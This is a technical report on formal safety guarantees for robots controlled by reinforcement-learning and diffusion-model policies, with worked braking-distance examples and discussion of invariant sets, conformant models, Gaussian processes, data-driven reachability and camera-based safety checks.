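# Formal safety guarantees for autonomous systems controlled by reinforcement learning and diffusion models

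## Learned controllers and what a safety guarantee says about them

A formal safety guarantee for an autonomous system is a mathematical proof that the system will not break a stated rule, such as "never touch the wall", as long as stated assumptions hold. If the controller consists of a few equations, engineers can often write such a proof by hand or with a theorem prover. Many newer robots instead use a neural network, a function with a very large number of parameters tuned by automatic training. Nobody can tell by reading those parameters what the network will output in a new situation. This report covers networks trained by reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error, and diffusion models, which turn random noise into a plan or a short sequence of actions.

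Some of these networks already run on commercial machines. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, reported that ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics had built reinforcement learning into the walking control of their four-legged robots, which do work such as industrial inspection. They also reported that a learned controller had reached champion level in drone racing. In urban driving, as of 2024, such systems had been tested only in simulation and in strictly confined field trials. The evidence for the successes is uneven. Tang and colleagues graded each work on a six-level scale, from "simulation only" to "commercial product", and warned that many papers describe a single real-world trial.

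Testing alone is a weak basis for trusting machines this complex. In *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), a paper on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical motion, Fulton and Platzer called it completely infeasible to establish the safety of self-driving cars statistically by testing. They also wrote that proofs are difficult because they are easiest for simple, predictable programs, whereas people value learned controllers for their flexibility in situations no programmer foresaw.

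### Policy, plant and surroundings

Robot control runs in a cycle. Many times a second the sensors deliver an observation, and the policy (the controller, here a neural network) turns it into an action. The plant, meaning the physical machine with its mass, motors and brakes, then moves. The surroundings (floor, walls, people, other vehicles) act on the machine at the same time. All this produces a new state and a new observation, and the cycle starts again. Control engineers call the whole arrangement the closed loop. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write it essentially as

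xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), with uₖ = π(xₖ),

where xₖ is the state at step k, uₖ the action, π the policy, f the dynamics of the plant and wₖ the disturbance, such as a gust or a bump in the floor. They assume that the policy receives the state itself, possibly with some measurement noise. A robot that steers by camera has to estimate its state first, and that adds a further source of error.

Consider a robot that drives straight towards a wall. Its state consists of two numbers, the distance d to the wall and the speed v. Its action is an acceleration, and its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s². Suppose that at each step the network commands braking of 1.8 m/s² when the correct value is 2 m/s², an error of only 10%. From 2 m/s, the robot now needs v²/(2 × 1.8) = 1.11 m to stop instead of v²/(2 × 2) = 1.00 m, so it crashes if the wall is 1.05 m away. A safety proof therefore has to cover the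 closed loop of network and robot, because the network's accuracy alone doesn't establish that the robot will stop in time.

### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

The designer of a reinforcement learning system specifies the possible states and actions and a reward, which is a number that follows each action: perhaps +1 for every metre of progress and −1,000 for a collision. The policy starts out close to random. As it acts, the training algorithm records states, actions and rewards and adjusts the network's parameters to increase the expected return, the average over many runs of

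r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

in which rₖ is the reward at step k and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Because the return runs over the future, the algorithm can trace a collision back to the late braking that caused it.

To improve, a reinforcement learning algorithm has to try actions whose effects it has no data on, and on a real machine some of those actions cause damage. As Tang and colleagues explain, collecting this experience in the physical world is often inefficient or unsafe, so engineers usually train in a simulator and then transfer the policy. No simulator matches the world exactly. For four-legged robots, researchers narrowed the gap by fitting models of the real actuators to measured data and by randomly varying the simulated dynamics during training, so that the policy would tolerate a range of machines. Both measures make success on the hardware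 more likely, but they don't provide the bound on the simulator's error that a safety proof needs.

A high expected return also does not guarantee safety. Suppose a shortcut close to the wall gains the robot 1 point per run but leads to a collision in one run out of 2,000, with a penalty of 1,000 points. Collisions then subtract an average of half a point per run, so the shortcut still raises the expected return and successful training will favour it. Discounting can make this worse. With γ = 0.99, a collision 500 steps ahead lowers the return by less than 1% of its penalty. The designer can raise the penalty, but the objective remains an average over runs, which does not limit what happens in any particular run.

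### How a diffusion model produces a plan or an action chunk

Diffusion models became known for generating images. Most robotics work that uses them builds on the version in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), and *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still treats that version as the standard formulation. It has both fixed and learned parts.

The fixed half, the forward process, destroys training data. It takes a clean example y₀ and adds Gaussian noise in many small steps with preset variances β₁, β₂ and so on. The result after i steps has a closed form:

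yᵢ = √sᵢ · y₀ + √(1 − sᵢ) · ε, with sᵢ = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − βᵢ),

where ε is a draw of standard Gaussian noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with variances that rise from 0.0001 to 0.02. At the last step s is about 0.00004, so the original survives at roughly 0.6% of its amplitude and the rest is noise.

The learned half runs the other way. In training, the algorithm picks a clean example, a random step i and a random ε, mixes them by the formula above and hands the mixture to a neural network, which has to output the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise ε and the network's estimate ε̂. To generate something new, the program starts from pure noise and repeats, for i from the last step down to 1,

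yᵢ₋₁ = (yᵢ − βᵢ/√(1 − sᵢ) · ε̂(yᵢ, i)) / √(1 − βᵢ) + σᵢz,

where z is fresh noise of preset strength σᵢ, absent in the final step. Each pass subtracts a little of the estimated noise. What remains at the end resembles the training data.

For robots, y represents a motion rather than an image. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, a model trained on whole trajectories. Each trajectory is a table whose columns each hold the state and action at one time step. Diffuser denoises all the columns together, then the robot executes the first action and plans again from the new state. The denoising step i is separate from the time step k in the robot's future, so a guarantee about one does not by itself give a guarantee about the other.

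*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) generates only actions, not future states. Its network takes the latest observations as input and denoises an action chunk, a short sequence of actions, which it learns to produce by imitating human demonstrations. The robot executes part of the chunk without replanning, and then the network generates another. Executing 8 steps at a time worked best on most of the tasks tested. Much shorter stretches made the motion less consistent, and longer ones made the robot react too slowly. Across 15 tasks, the method beat earlier ones by 46.9% on average.

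Randomness is one of the properties behind that success that complicate a safety proof. If demonstrations show a robot passing an obstacle on both the left and the right, a network that outputs their average would steer into the middle. A diffusion policy picks one side, depending partly on the random noise it starts from. The same observation can therefore lead to different motions, and a hundred harmless samples do not guarantee that the next will be harmless. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SafeDiffuser* that a trajectory that starts as Gaussian noise very probably violates the safety constraints at first. Ordinary denoising has no step that forces the finished trajectory to satisfy them, and Xiao and colleagues found no earlier established safety guarantees for such planners.

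The robot also acts on old information while it carries out a chunk of actions. In one real-robot experiment, Chi and colleagues issued 10 commands a second. At that rate a chunk of 8 actions lasts 0.8 seconds, and the robot from the wall example, moving at a steady 2 m/s, would cover 1.6 m before a new observation could change its course. Computing the chunk takes time too. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 denoising steps but used a faster sampling scheme with 10 steps at run time, which gave a delay of 0.1 seconds on a desktop graphics card. According to *STEP* (2026), high-quality actions usually require nearly 100 steps, which at the same time per step could mean a delay of up to a second.

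A chunk also depends on an implicit prediction of how the plant will respond. Chi and colleagues showed this for a linear plant, xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ plus noise, whose demonstrator follows the rule uₖ = −Kxₖ. For the action j steps ahead, the ideal network outputs −K(A − BK)ʲxₖ, which depends on the plant's matrices A and B. With A = B = 1 and K = 0.5, the chunk from state x is −0.5x, −0.25x, −0.125x and so on, because each action should halve the remaining state. If a heavy load changes B, the later entries are wrong even though the first still follows the demonstrator's rule. *Theoretical Closed-loop Stability Bounds for Dynamical System Coupled with Diffusion Policies* (2025) starts from the same observation, that the policy must implicitly learn the closed-loop dynamics.

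### Three meanings of "black box"

People use "black box" to describe a learned controller, a machine without a known model, and surroundings that nobody can predict. These gaps in knowledge are separate, and each blocks different proofs.

If the policy is the black box, an engineer can run the network but cannot analyse it, perhaps because a supplier keeps the parameters secret or the network is too large for the analysis tools. This rules out proofs about the network as a function, such as "for every distance below one metre, the output is full braking". The engineer can still run statistical tests or add a safety filter, a separate component that checks each proposed action before the machine carries it out, because neither requires knowing how the network chose the action.

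An unknown plant is a more serious problem. With complete access to the network's parameters, an engineer can establish that the robot will command full braking, but where it then stops depends on its mass, its tyres and the floor. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) states that hard guarantees require a conformant model, which is a simplified model whose predicted range of behaviour contains everything the real machine does. Where no such model exists, this whole class of methods does not apply. The engineer can still estimate a failure rate from test runs, or try to learn bounds on the dynamics first. For the second approach, Brunke and colleagues split the dynamics into a known part, which comes from prior knowledge, and an uncertain part, which must be learned from data. Engineers usually know some of the dynamics, so the useful question is how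 large the uncertain part can get.

No policy or plant model can guarantee "no collisions" in unpredictable surroundings, because a person can run into a robot that is standing still. Engineers therefore assume limits on how others behave, such as a top walking speed, or weaken the rule. Krasowski and colleagues describe the weaker versions as legal or passive safety, which do not count unavoidable collisions that others cause. Passive safety requires a robot to be at rest by the time anything hits it. Unpredictable surroundings also undermine statistical claims, because a failure rate from last year's test runs carries over only if pedestrians still behave the same way.

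So saying that a method "works for black-box systems" means little until the reader knows which of the three the phrase refers to. For example, a filter that accepts any policy may still depend entirely on an accurate model of the plant.

### Writing the claim down

A safety claim can be proved or refuted only if it specifies five things: the safety rule, the starting states, the time horizon, the allowed disturbances and the strength of the guarantee. Leaving any of them vague can make the claim useless. For example, a robot half a metre from a wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s satisfies "no collision within the next 0.2 seconds", because it covers only 0.4 m in that time, but this horizon is too short to include the collision that follows.

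Brunke and colleagues distinguish three strengths of safety guarantee. They express each safety rule as a function c that must not be positive; for the wall, c can be −d. Under a hard guarantee, c ≤ 0 at every step, for every disturbance in the allowed set. Under a probabilistic guarantee, c ≤ 0 with probability at least p. The weakest form only encourages safety, for example through a penalty in the training objective or a limit on the expected total of violations per run. A limit of 0.1 expected violations allows one collision in every ten runs, or ten in one run out of every hundred.

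According to Krasowski and colleagues' survey, most research on safe reinforcement learning at the time fell into this weakest class. These methods have the advantage of needing no explicit model of the machine, but the trained policy only tends to behave safely. The reward may omit an important detail, and policies often do badly in states unlike those in their training. Constrained reinforcement learning, which includes the limit on violations in the training problem, also belongs to this class unless a separate proof accompanies it.

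The strength of a probabilistic safety claim depends on whether the probability applies to each time step or to the whole run. In the formula of Brunke and colleagues, it applies to each step separately. If a policy is safe with probability 99.9% at each step and the steps are independent, the probability of completing 1,000 steps without a violation is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At ten decisions a second, such a run lasts 100 seconds. To reach 99.9% for the whole run, the policy would need a failure rate of about one in a million per step.

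Independence between steps is often a poor assumption, and without it the same per-step safety rate of 99.9% can correspond to very different rates per run. Suppose each run has 1,000 steps. If one run in a thousand violates the safety requirement at every step and the others have no violations, 99.9% of runs are safe. If every run contains exactly one violation, at a random step, no run is safe. Without information on how violations cluster, the per-run rate could be anywhere from 0 to 99.9%.

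Averages over starting states hide failures in a similar way. A robot that is safe in 99% of runs may fail occasionally from any starting state, or it may fail every time from a corner of the building where 1% of its runs begin. A safety claim for a diffusion policy must also be explicit about whether it covers every initial noise sample or holds with some probability over those samples.

Fulton and Platzer use the same reasoning against leaving out unlikely disturbances. If a disturbance has an independent 5% chance of occurring at each decision during a drive, the chance of meeting it at least once in 100 decisions is over 99%. They argue that, unless a probabilistic answer is good enough, the analysis should include every possible disturbance regardless of its probability.

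### Safe now, and able to stay safe

The robot and wall example also shows that checking whether the current state breaks a rule is not enough to prevent a collision. The safe set contains all states that currently break no rule, which in this example are those with d ≥ 0. The robot is in this set when it is half a metre from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s. Even if it immediately brakes as hard as it can, it hits the wall 0.29 seconds later at 1.4 m/s. A monitor that tested only for d ≥ 0 would report no problem until the impact.

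The engineer needs an invariant set, a part of the safe set from which some permitted action always keeps the machine inside that part. The stopping distance at 2 m/s² is v²/(2 × 2) = v²/4, which suggests the set of all states with d ≥ v²/4. At 2 m/s, the robot must therefore have at least 1.0 m in front of it. This set is invariant because full braking keeps the margin d − v²/4 constant until the robot stops. During braking, d shrinks at the rate v, and v²/4 shrinks at the rate (2v/4) × 2, which is also v. A margin that is not negative when braking starts therefore never becomes negative. Outside the set, no action can stop the robot in time, because even full braking, the strongest action available, needs more distance than remains.

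Krasowski and colleagues turn this idea into a general argument by induction. Their verification procedure marks a state as provably safe only if some action leads, under every modelled disturbance, to states that are also provably safe. If the robot starts in such a state and takes only such actions, every later state is provably safe too. The procedure never accepts a dangerous action, but it can reject a harmless one. The provably safe states can therefore be fewer than the states from which the robot could stay safe, which restricts its movement more than necessary.

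Fulton and Platzer give a complete written claim for a car that approaches a fixed obstacle, and with small changes it fits the robot. The car brakes at a rate B, and a disturbance of at most e, which must be smaller than B, can push it forward. The car is assumed to start more than v²/(2(B − e)) from the obstacle, where v is its speed. In each round of the control loop, the controller may always brake, but it may accelerate only if enough braking distance will remain after the longest possible wait for its next decision. The disturbance takes any allowed value, and the car moves according to its equations of motion. The claim is that the car is still short of the obstacle after any number of rounds, which is a hard guarantee without a time limit. No algorithm can settle every claim of this form, so developers find the proofs by combining manual work with automated search, and a theorem prover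 checks them.

With B = 2 and no disturbance, the required distance is the v²/4 from above, except that Fulton and Platzer require strictly more, so that the robot never even touches the obstacle. If a slope or a slippery patch can reduce braking by 0.5 m/s², the requirement grows to v²/3, or 1.33 m at 2 m/s. The theorem applies only while the equations and the bound on the disturbance are accurate. If a robot moving at 2 m/s relies on a proof that assumed no disturbance and starts braking 1.0 m from the obstacle, that same slippery patch will cause it to hit the obstacle at 1 m/s.

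## Bounding what is unknown about the machine, its surroundings and its sensors

The proofs for the robot and the wall assumed that the braking power and a limit on disturbances were known. Engineers cannot get these numbers from test data alone.

### Why data alone gives no guarantee

Suppose an engineer measures how hard the robot brakes at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 m/s and reads 2 m/s² each time. A plant that brakes at 2 m/s² at every speed fits these readings and stops from 2 m/s in 1.00 m. A plant that brakes at 2 − |cos(2πv)| m/s², where v is the speed in m/s, also fits them, because the cosine is zero at all four tested speeds. Halfway between those speeds, its braking drops to 1 m/s², and it needs 1.54 m to stop from 2 m/s. If the robot is moving at 2 m/s and starts braking 1.2 m from the wall, it stops in time if it behaves like the first plant but crashes if it behaves like the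 second.

The same construction works against any finite data set. For any plant f, we can add a term that is zero at every recorded state and action and grows with distance to the nearest one. The new plant matches the whole record and can differ from f by any amount elsewhere. More tests shrink the gaps between recorded points but never close them. Requiring smooth dynamics does not help either, because the added term can also be smooth (for example, cos² instead of |cos|). *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) accordingly calls safe learning about an unknown plant impossible without further assumptions.

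A safety guarantee for a machine with unknown dynamics always combines data with an assumption that rules out any dangerous dynamics consistent with the data. If the assumption is false, the proof does not apply to the real machine, however much data it uses.

### Assumptions that make the data count

Most methods assume bounded noise, for instance that a deceleration reading is never off by more than 0.05 m/s². Without a bound, any deviation in the data could be either noise or a real change in the machine. Gaussian noise is unbounded. Engineers can model it with a range that contains it with a stated probability, but then the guarantee also becomes probabilistic.

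A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the dynamics can change. For any two points a and b,

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖.

Suppose the robot's braking can change by at most L = 1.6 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. All four tests measured 2 m/s², and every speed up to 2 m/s lies within 0.25 m/s of one of them, so braking never falls below 2 − 1.6 × 0.25 = 1.6 m/s². This value of L rules out the cosine plant, whose braking changes by up to 6.3 m/s² per 1 m/s. But the engineer still has to justify it, because the steepest change in the data gives only a lower bound on L. Here the readings are all equal, so estimating L from them would give 0 and "prove" a braking power of 2 m/s² at every speed.

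A Gaussian process replaces the strict limit with a probability distribution over possible functions. For each state and action it gives a predicted value μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near the data and large far away. How quickly σ grows depends on a length scale that the engineer chooses or fits. With a common choice of prior, one exact measurement and a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s² before any data, the value at a distance r from the measurement is

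σ = 0.4 × √(1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²)),

where ℓ is the length scale. At r = 0.5 m/s, two standard deviations come to 0.38 m/s² if ℓ is 1 m/s, but only 0.20 m/s² if ℓ is 2 m/s. The engineer has halved the uncertainty without taking another measurement.

The fourth option is a physical model with uncertain parameters. Suppose the brakes always deliver 20 N and the robot weighs 10 kg empty and at most 12.5 kg loaded. By Newton's second law, its deceleration is between 20/12.5 = 1.6 and 20/10 = 2 m/s². These bounds hold even at speeds nobody has tested, because the mass is the only unknown. They can be wrong if the equation leaves something out, such as brakes that weaken when hot.

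### Building a conformant model

A conformant model puts such assumptions in a form a proof can use. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) requires the model's reachable set, the range of outputs it predicts, to contain the real system's outputs at every time step of every possible test case. A test case consists of a starting state and a sequence of inputs.

For the robot, the construction can start from a nominal model in which full braking lowers the speed by 0.2 m/s every 0.1 seconds, or 2 m/s². The engineer then decides where uncertainty enters, here by setting the braking to 2 + u, with u anywhere between −α and α. Suppose four tests give 1.95, 1.82, 2.03 and 1.70 m/s². The smallest α that makes all four possible is 0.30, so the model allows braking between 1.70 and 2.30 m/s², although no test exceeded 2.03. Lützow and Althoff also let the centre of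 the range move, which here gives 1.865 ± 0.165. The worst case is still 1.70 m/s², but the range no longer extends above the strongest braking measured.

Real robots have many uncertain quantities, and their tests last many time steps. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, give each quantity its own scaling factor and linearise the model along each test run. The requirement that each measurement lie in the reachable set can then be written as linear inequalities. A linear program, a type of optimisation problem that can be solved quickly, finds the scaling factors that satisfy all of them and keep the reachable sets small. Linearising introduces an error, so the method enlarges the uncertainty by a bound on that error.

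Sometimes no scaling factors can explain the measurements. If a pendulum model allows no disturbance in the angle, for example, the equations fix the next angle exactly, and no amount of uncertainty elsewhere can explain a measured angle that deviates from it. The engineer then has to let uncertainty enter in more places or change the equations.

A model can conform to measured behavior in different senses. Lützow and colleagues illustrate this with a pendulum at rest that is pushed once, to either +a or −a, and gives the same reading at the next two steps. The reachable set is {−a, a} at both steps, so checking each step separately would accept the sequence "+a, then −a", which the pendulum cannot produce. This looser check, called reachset conformance, is enough to rule out collisions, because a collision depends only on which positions the robot can reach at each moment. Verifying rules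 about the order of events requires trace conformance, under which the model must reproduce each measured run as a whole.

None of this proves that the model covers behaviour that did not appear in any test. Lützow and Althoff write that conformance can be checked for the samples but not proven in general. Some works define conformance by the samples. For example, *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) calls a model of a physical robot conformant if every measured output lies in the computed reachable set. A model described as conformant may therefore cover only what the machine did in the tests, not everything it can do.

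Lützow and colleagues do prove a probabilistic statement about new runs. If the n test runs and the new run are independent draws from the same distribution, and the model has d scaling factors, then the probability that the model covers the new run is on average at least

1 − d/(n + 1).

For the robot with one scaling factor, this gives only 80% coverage with four tests and 99% with 99 tests. These figures are averages over possible data sets, so an unlucky set can give lower coverage. A stronger version of the theorem limits that risk. With one scaling factor, the coverage is at least 1 − ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, so 90 tests give at least 95% coverage with 99% confidence. For the pendulum, which has five factors, 500 runs give 95% coverage with confidence above 99.9999%, and 98% coverage at about the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs.

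This bound was checked in simulation on 2,400 models, each fitted to its own set of pendulum runs. Five models fell below the guaranteed coverage, compared with the roughly 24 that the theorem allows at 99% confidence. For recorded data from a six-joint industrial robot, using a separate factor for each uncertain quantity would have required at least 24 factors and given weak guarantees, so the number was reduced to 7 or 13, depending on the type of conformance. The recorded signals were also smoothed first, so the guarantee applies to the smoothed signals.

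Like any failure rate from test runs, these percentages apply only in conditions similar to the tests, so results from a dry floor do not apply to a wet one. For a hard guarantee, the engineer has to argue from physics that the bounds, usually widened by a safety factor, cover every case.

Contact makes the modelling harder because forces change abruptly when a gripper touches a table, and a modest Lipschitz constant no longer describes the motion. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, use a model that switches between simple linear dynamics and include uncertainty in both the motion and the moment of switching. They demonstrated it on two robots with three degrees of freedom each.

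### Reachable sets computed directly from data

An engineer without any equations for the plant can also compute reachable sets from recordings. Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, do this for robots whose dynamics they treat as a black box. They assume that the noise stays within a known set, that the dynamics have a known Lipschitz constant L, and that every possible state and action lies within a known distance δ of a recorded one. For each step of a planned sequence of actions, the algorithm does the following:

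1. It fits a linear model to the recorded transitions around the current state and action.
2. It finds the largest errors, in both directions, that this linear model makes on the recorded data.
3. It widens that range by the noise bound, because noise affected the recordings.
4. It adds the noise bound again, because noise will also act on the next real step.
5. It adds a margin of Lδ/2 in each direction for points between the recorded ones.

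Suppose the linear model predicts that the robot slows from 2.00 to 1.80 m/s in 0.1 seconds. On the recorded data its errors range from −0.01 to +0.02 m/s, the noise bound is 0.005 m/s, L is 1 and δ is 0.02 m/s. The predicted speed then lies between 1.80 − 0.01 − 0.005 − 0.005 − 0.01 = 1.77 m/s and 1.80 + 0.02 + 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.01 = 1.84 m/s. The next step starts from this whole range and adds the same margins again. If the errors stay this large, the range is 0.7 m/s wide after a second. Such methods therefore predict only a short way ahead and require each plan to end with the robot at a standstill.

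Selim and colleagues prove that a robot that starts safe stays safe if it carries out only plans whose reachable sets avoid all obstacles, and otherwise continues its last safe plan. The proof also assumes that the robot can brake to a stop and stay there, and that it senses all obstacles immediately and accurately. The check itself belongs to the next section. Their experiments, all in simulation, compared it with the same kind of learned policy without a check:

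| Simulated robot | Collisions with the check | Collisions without it | Mean computing time with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtlebot 3 (wheeled) | 0% | 48% | 50 ms |
| Quadrotor | 0% | 59% | 60 ms |
| Point mass | 0% | 11.4% | 30 ms |
| Hexarotor in wind | 0% | 63% | 72 ms |

The check also helped the robots finish their tasks. The Turtlebot reached its goal in 57% of runs instead of 42%, and the quadrotor in 76% instead of 54%. Of three other safe learning methods, two had no collisions on the first three robots but had collision rates of 2% and 7% on the hexarotor, and the third had collisions on all four.

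These results are weaker support for the proof than they look. Selim and colleagues recorded only 500 time steps per robot, found that this was enough in practice, and left how much data is needed to future work. They also estimated L from the recordings. Even without position, which does not affect the dynamics, the point mass has four dimensions, two each for velocity and acceleration in the plane. A regular grid of 500 points would then have fewer than five points along each axis, so the distance δ is large, and an L estimated from such sparse data may be too small. The wind was constant and also blew during data collection, so the zero in the last row is not evidence about gusts.

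### Safe learning with Gaussian processes

Berkenkamp and colleagues' paper is the usual starting point for safe reinforcement learning with Gaussian processes. Earlier work had used Gaussian processes to tune a few controller parameters safely, or to find where a fixed controller is safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues improved a neural network policy and enlarged its safe region at the same time.

They start from a physical model with an unknown error and use a Gaussian process to estimate the true dynamics. Their central assumption is that, with probability at least 1 − δ (here a failure probability, not a distance),

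‖f(x, u) − μₙ(x, u)‖ ≤ βₙσₙ(x, u)

for all states x, all actions u and all amounts of data n at once. They show that this holds if the unknown error is regular enough. Its size in a certain norm, which measures how large and how wiggly a function is, must not exceed a number B, and βₙ grows with B. As with the Lipschitz constant, somebody has to know B in advance.

The safe region comes from a Lyapunov function v, which works like an energy. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and should fall at every step. If v falls from every state where it is at most c (apart from the target itself), the machine can never leave that region, which is therefore an invariant set. Since the next state is uncertain, the algorithm uses the highest value that v could take there according to the Gaussian process. It can test only finitely many states, so it lays a grid over the state space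 and demands a larger fall at each grid point. The extra amount is

(L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v) × τ,

where the constants limit how fast v, the dynamics and the policy change, and τ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. If all three constants are 1 and τ is 0.05, v must fall by more than 0.15 at each grid point.

Learning starts from a simple policy that is already safe in a small region. Among the states and actions that provably keep the machine inside that region, the algorithm tries the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. It then updates the Gaussian process, improves the policy and computes the largest region it can now prove safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this algorithm never leaves the true safe region, with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole learning process. They also prove that it eventually explores about as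 much as an algorithm given a nearly exact model of the dynamics inside its initial safe set.

In their experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons learned to balance a simulated inverted pendulum. They gave it a physical model with too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the safe region had grown considerably and the pendulum had never fallen. But the theoretical value of βₙ was too cautious for efficient learning, so they fixed it at 2. They note that the bound then holds with high probability at each state separately, not for all states together. The theorem's guarantee therefore did not cover the experiment.

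### How the need for data grows with dimension

Methods that rely only on a Lipschitz constant need a data point near every state and action. Covering a unit square with one point in each cell of side 0.05 takes 20 × 20 = 400 points, and covering a six-dimensional unit cube takes 20⁶, or 64 million. At ten measurements a second, the square takes 40 seconds and the six-dimensional cube takes 74 days. The industrial robot mentioned above has twelve state variables (an angle and a speed for each joint), and covering them would take about 13 million years, even without the six motor torques. Halving the spacing doubles the number of points for each dimension, so six dimensions require 64 times as many.

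The grid used by Berkenkamp and colleagues has the same problem, although its points require computing time instead of measurements. For larger systems, they suggest a grid that is fine only where the proof requires it.

Physical knowledge reduces the need for data far more than faster hardware could. If the dynamics are the same everywhere on the floor, position is no longer a dimension that the data must cover. If the equations of motion are known apart from the mass and one friction coefficient, only those two numbers must be determined, however many joints the robot has. Similarly, the coverage bound of Lützow and colleagues depends on the number of scaling factors, not the number of states. However, the engineer must then justify the equations as well as the data.

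### Errors in distance and movement nearby

A guarantee also needs bounds on sensor error. Suppose the robot's braking may fall to 1.6 m/s² and its distance sensor may be wrong by up to 0.1 m. From 2 m/s the robot now needs 2²/(2 × 1.6) = 1.25 m to stop. The true distance may be 0.1 m less than the reading, so the sensor must show at least 1.35 m, where 1.0 m was enough before. If the speed reading can also be 0.1 m/s too low, the robot may be moving at 2.1 m/s, and the required distance reading rises to 1.48 m.

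People moving near the robot can add more to the required braking distance than all of these uncertainties combined. Selim and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that obstacles do not move. Suppose instead that a person may walk towards the robot at up to 1.5 m/s. The robot takes 1.25 seconds to stop, during which the person can cover 1.88 m, so the robot must start braking at a measured distance of about 3.2 m to stop before they meet. Data cannot prove this bound either, because a year of recordings in which nobody walked faster than 1.5 m/s doesn't rule out someone running at 4 m/s the next day.

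### Cameras

An error bound in metres may not be enough for camera-based control. The safety rule is defined in terms of positions, but the policy receives pixels, and no known equation gives the image a camera will produce at a given position. The same position looks different at night, in rain or with a new poster on the wall.

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, bridge the gap with an object detector. They train it on synthetic images, made by pasting pictures of the relevant objects onto a background, and use it to extract positions. The policy still sees the whole image, but a check proved with a theorem prover uses only the extracted positions. For a vehicle that approaches an obstacle, the check allows an acceleration a only if

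2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv),

where d is the measured distance, ε the largest error in it, B the braking power and T the longest time between two decisions. With full braking, a = −B, the last term vanishes and the condition becomes d > v²/(2B) + ε, which is the calculation that gave 1.35 m above.

Their theorem guarantees that the robot never takes an unsafe action during training or afterwards, provided that the detector's error never exceeds ε, the model of the dynamics is correct and at least one safe action always exists. In four simple simulated tasks, the method took no unsafe actions, whereas the same learning algorithm without the check took between 3,733 and 14,108. With the check, final rewards were higher in three tasks and slightly lower in the fourth.

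Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that no method existed for verifying that a detector's errors stay below ε, and that they knew of no compelling evidence that such a bound describes all the ways detectors fail. For example, a bound on position error does not cover a detector that misses an obstacle entirely. Their test images were also plain drawings, and separate sensors supplied speed and heading.

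Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, work in the opposite direction, from positions to images. They train a generator, a network that takes a state and a short vector z and produces the image a camera might see in that state. The vector represents everything else that affects the image, such as light or road texture. From a given starting state, a verification program computes all states the vehicle could reach within K steps for every possible z. The generator and the policy together form one large network, whose output such programs can bound (see "Proving safety of the trained network itself" for how).

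The guarantee is "semi-probabilistic" because it covers the worst case over images but only a probability over starting states. If a share p of N randomly drawn starting states passes verification, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new start is safe for K steps is at least

p − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starts and δ = 0.05, so they subtract 3 percentage points from the share of starts that passed, and the guarantee cannot exceed 97%. They tested the method on a simulated taxiing aircraft, a simulated car, a model car on a physical miniature road and a simulated drone. It gave higher guaranteed probabilities than earlier training methods. For the drone, they list limits on altitude and tilt as properties, but not distance from the obstacle.

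The theorem assumes known dynamics and a generator that can come within a fixed distance ε of every real image. To test the second assumption, Ma and colleagues searched for the input z that best reproduced each test image and reported the average error. An average can't show that every image is within ε, because one scene that the generator can't reproduce hardly changes it. The images were also much smaller than those from real cameras, at 8 × 16 grey pixels for the vehicles and 64 × 64 for the drone.

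A safety check can also use a learned latent space instead of positions. One network compresses each camera image into a short vector, another predicts how an action will change that vector, and the check tests whether the predicted vector falls in a region marked as dangerous. This suits rules that are hard to express in positions, such as "do not spill". A proof about the vectors applies to the real robot only if no safe situation has the same vector as a dangerous one and the prediction error has a known bound. Both conditions must hold for images the networks have never processed, so a finite set of recordings cannot prove them without a further assumption.

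### When a bound turns out to be wrong

A wrong bound on the plant can be detected when a measured state falls outside the range the model predicted. As Hunt and colleagues describe, Fulton and Platzer's method checks for this with a model monitor, which compares each observed change of state with the changes the model allows. Suppose the robot brakes fully from 2 m/s. If the model assumes braking of at least 1.6 m/s², the speed after 0.1 seconds should be at most 1.84 m/s. A sensor reading of 1.88 m/s would mean braking of only about 1.2 m/s², and a sensor error of 0.01 m/s is too small to explain the difference.

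By then it may be too late. If the robot started to brake at a measured distance of 1.35 m, the true distance may have been 1.25 m, and with a deceleration of 1.2 m/s² it will hit the wall at 1 m/s. An alarm usually triggers a switch to the backup controller, but here the backup controller is full braking, which is already running and has become weaker. The alarm is useful only if it comes while there is distance to spare. A short brake test at the start of each shift would reveal the problem in time. The robot could then keep a measured distance of 1.77 m at 2 m/s, or drive more slowly.

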